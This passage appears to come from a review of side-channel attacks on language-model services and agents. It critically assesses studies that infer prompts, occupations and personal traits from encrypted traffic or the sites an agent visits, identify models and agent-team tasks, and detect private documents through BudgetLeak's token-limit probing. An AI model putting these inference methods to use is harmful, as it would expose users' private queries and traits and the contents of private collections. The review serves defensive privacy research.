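The experiment favored the attacker in several ways. The researchers designed the prompts to make each GPT use its special tools, discarded short text-only conversations and left out GPTs without such tools. They split the recordings at random, so the training and test data came from the same three cloud machines, and the results give little evidence of how well AgentPrint would work with another user's browser and network. Each recording of a given GPT had its own prompt, which rules out simple memorization of prompts. AgentPrint also combines packet timing with the amount of data, so its scores do not measure timing alone.

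Zhang and colleagues then tried to guess people's occupations from the GPTs they used. Their top three guesses from 11 occupational groups included the right one for 73.9 percent of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 69.1 percent of 49 real people. Language models had generated the simulated users' workdays and selected their GPTs.

The result for real people is weaker than it looks, because 33 of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so always naming those three groups would have been right 67 percent of the time. The first guess is better evidence, since it was right for 46 percent of people, compared with 27 percent for always guessing "manager". However, the data came from a survey, not from recorded traffic. Participants ranked the GPTs they would probably use, and the researchers added identification errors at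 the rate AgentPrint had made them.

### Research agents on the user's own computer

Running a model locally keeps the prompt from a model provider, but a local agent that searches the web contacts each site it visits from the user's own connection. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visited roughly 70 to 140 different sites per question. The user's internet provider can see which sites the agent visits, when it visits them and how much data is transferred, unless the user hides this with a tool such as a VPN.

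In the attack, GPT-4o received five examples of prompts and the sites an agent had visited for each, then guessed the prompt behind a new list of sites. GPT-4 rated how closely the guesses matched 20 test prompts. The average scores, out of 1, were 0.77 for purpose and 0.74 for the kind of source needed, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. The paper's abstract describes the first two results as recovering over 73 percent of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge", a figure that refers to average similarity, not the share of prompts recovered.

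Timing made no consistent difference. When the researchers added the visit times, the score for purpose fell to 0.73, but a general similarity rating rose from 0.42 to 0.46. The leak came from the choice of sites, so delaying the visits would not have stopped it. Running one decoy question alongside the real one lowered the score for purpose to 0.61 but required a second research job.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer 32 personal traits from a simulated week of browsing by each of 35 invented people. The attack typically inferred 12 to 14 traits, and at most 19, with a similarity score above 0.7. Some were easy to infer because the researchers had written a few of each person's traits into the prompts, openly or by implication. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90, but an attacker could guess both fairly well without any traffic, because most Americans are insured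 and few are veterans.

### The September 2026 benchmark

Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark covers both single model calls and teams of agents. The main results in the paper are lower than the figures in its abstract:

| What the observer identified | Abstract | Main results | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models replied | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
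| Which of 10 kinds of task a team of agents did | up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% | 10% |

The number of team runs also differs, with 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the text. The abstract and text may describe different versions of the experiment. The lower scores are safer to use because the paper explains how they were obtained.

The researchers split their data well. They kept all repeats of each prompt or team task together in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier could not succeed by recognizing one it had already seen. But the benchmark's 60,000 single-call interactions came from only 60 prompts, ten of each kind, each sent 100 times to each of ten models. The repeats don't show how well the attack would work on a wider range of questions.

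The self-hosted models were also small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the teams' traffic inside the machine, where internet delays could not affect it. The high score for identifying models may also depend partly on the server's formatting. The size of the smallest burst of data in a reply hardly varied for any one model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. A status message whose length depends on the model could produce this pattern, and padding could remove it.

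The teams had two to five agents, all using the same model with 3 billion parameters. Their tasks included fixing software bugs, analyzing contracts and answering clinical questions. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model but not the messages between agents. Many of the classifier's most useful features measured how much text the agents sent to the model. Several kinds of task came from separate test collections with their own formats, so the classifier may have recognized the format as well as the task itself.

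The researchers therefore also trained a classifier only on the pattern of timing, pauses and bursts, without packet sizes or data volume. It identified the task 54 percent of the time for teams whose agents all talked to one another and 59 percent for teams with a central planner. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the sequence of steps can reveal a task. The patterns depended heavily on how the team was organized. When a classifier using all features was trained on one kind of team and tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent.

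An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the task 66.5 percent of the time when the team had no central planner and 78 percent of the time when it had one.

### BudgetLeak and the token limit

*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on retrieval systems that measures how replies change under a token limit, rather than how long they take. The attacker already has a text, such as a medical conversation, and wants to know whether the system's private document collection contains it.

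BudgetLeak tests whether the collection a model retrieves from contains a particular text. The attacker asks the same question repeatedly, with reply limits of 10 tokens, 20 tokens and so on, and compares each reply with the answer in the text. If the collection contains the text, the model can use the retrieved answer, and its replies quickly get closer to that answer as the limit rises. Otherwise the model relies on what it learned in training, and its replies improve more slowly. In one test on medical conversations, BudgetLeak was right 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for the best earlier method.

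The signal is in the text of the replies, so releasing them on a fixed schedule would not weaken the attack. Removing the customer's control over the limit might not help much either. If the limit only cuts a reply short, an attacker could get a similar series by cutting one long reply at different points.

### Slow tools and the order of results

Delays can also change what an agent answers. Suppose an agent starts two searches at once and adds each result to the prompt as it arrives. If the first search is slower than the second, the results appear in the opposite order. If it exceeds a time limit, the model may have to answer without its result. In both cases the delay affects the answer by changing the model's input, as in the Claude Code bug.

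*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* names lateness as one way an assistant's memory of its user can fail before the model starts writing. Delays on the study's computer could also depend heavily on what it had done earlier, because it held one model at a time and took about 95 seconds to load one with 14 billion parameters. An agent that waited at most 30 seconds for a second opinion from that model would get one only if the model was already loaded.

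How often such delays change an answer depends on the developer's time limits and on how sensitive the model is to missing or reordered results. A developer could measure this by replaying the same saved tool results with different delays. Sorting parallel results into a fixed order before the model reads them removes the effect of arrival order, if they all arrive. The effect of time limits is harder to remove, because an agent without them has to wait for its slowest tool.
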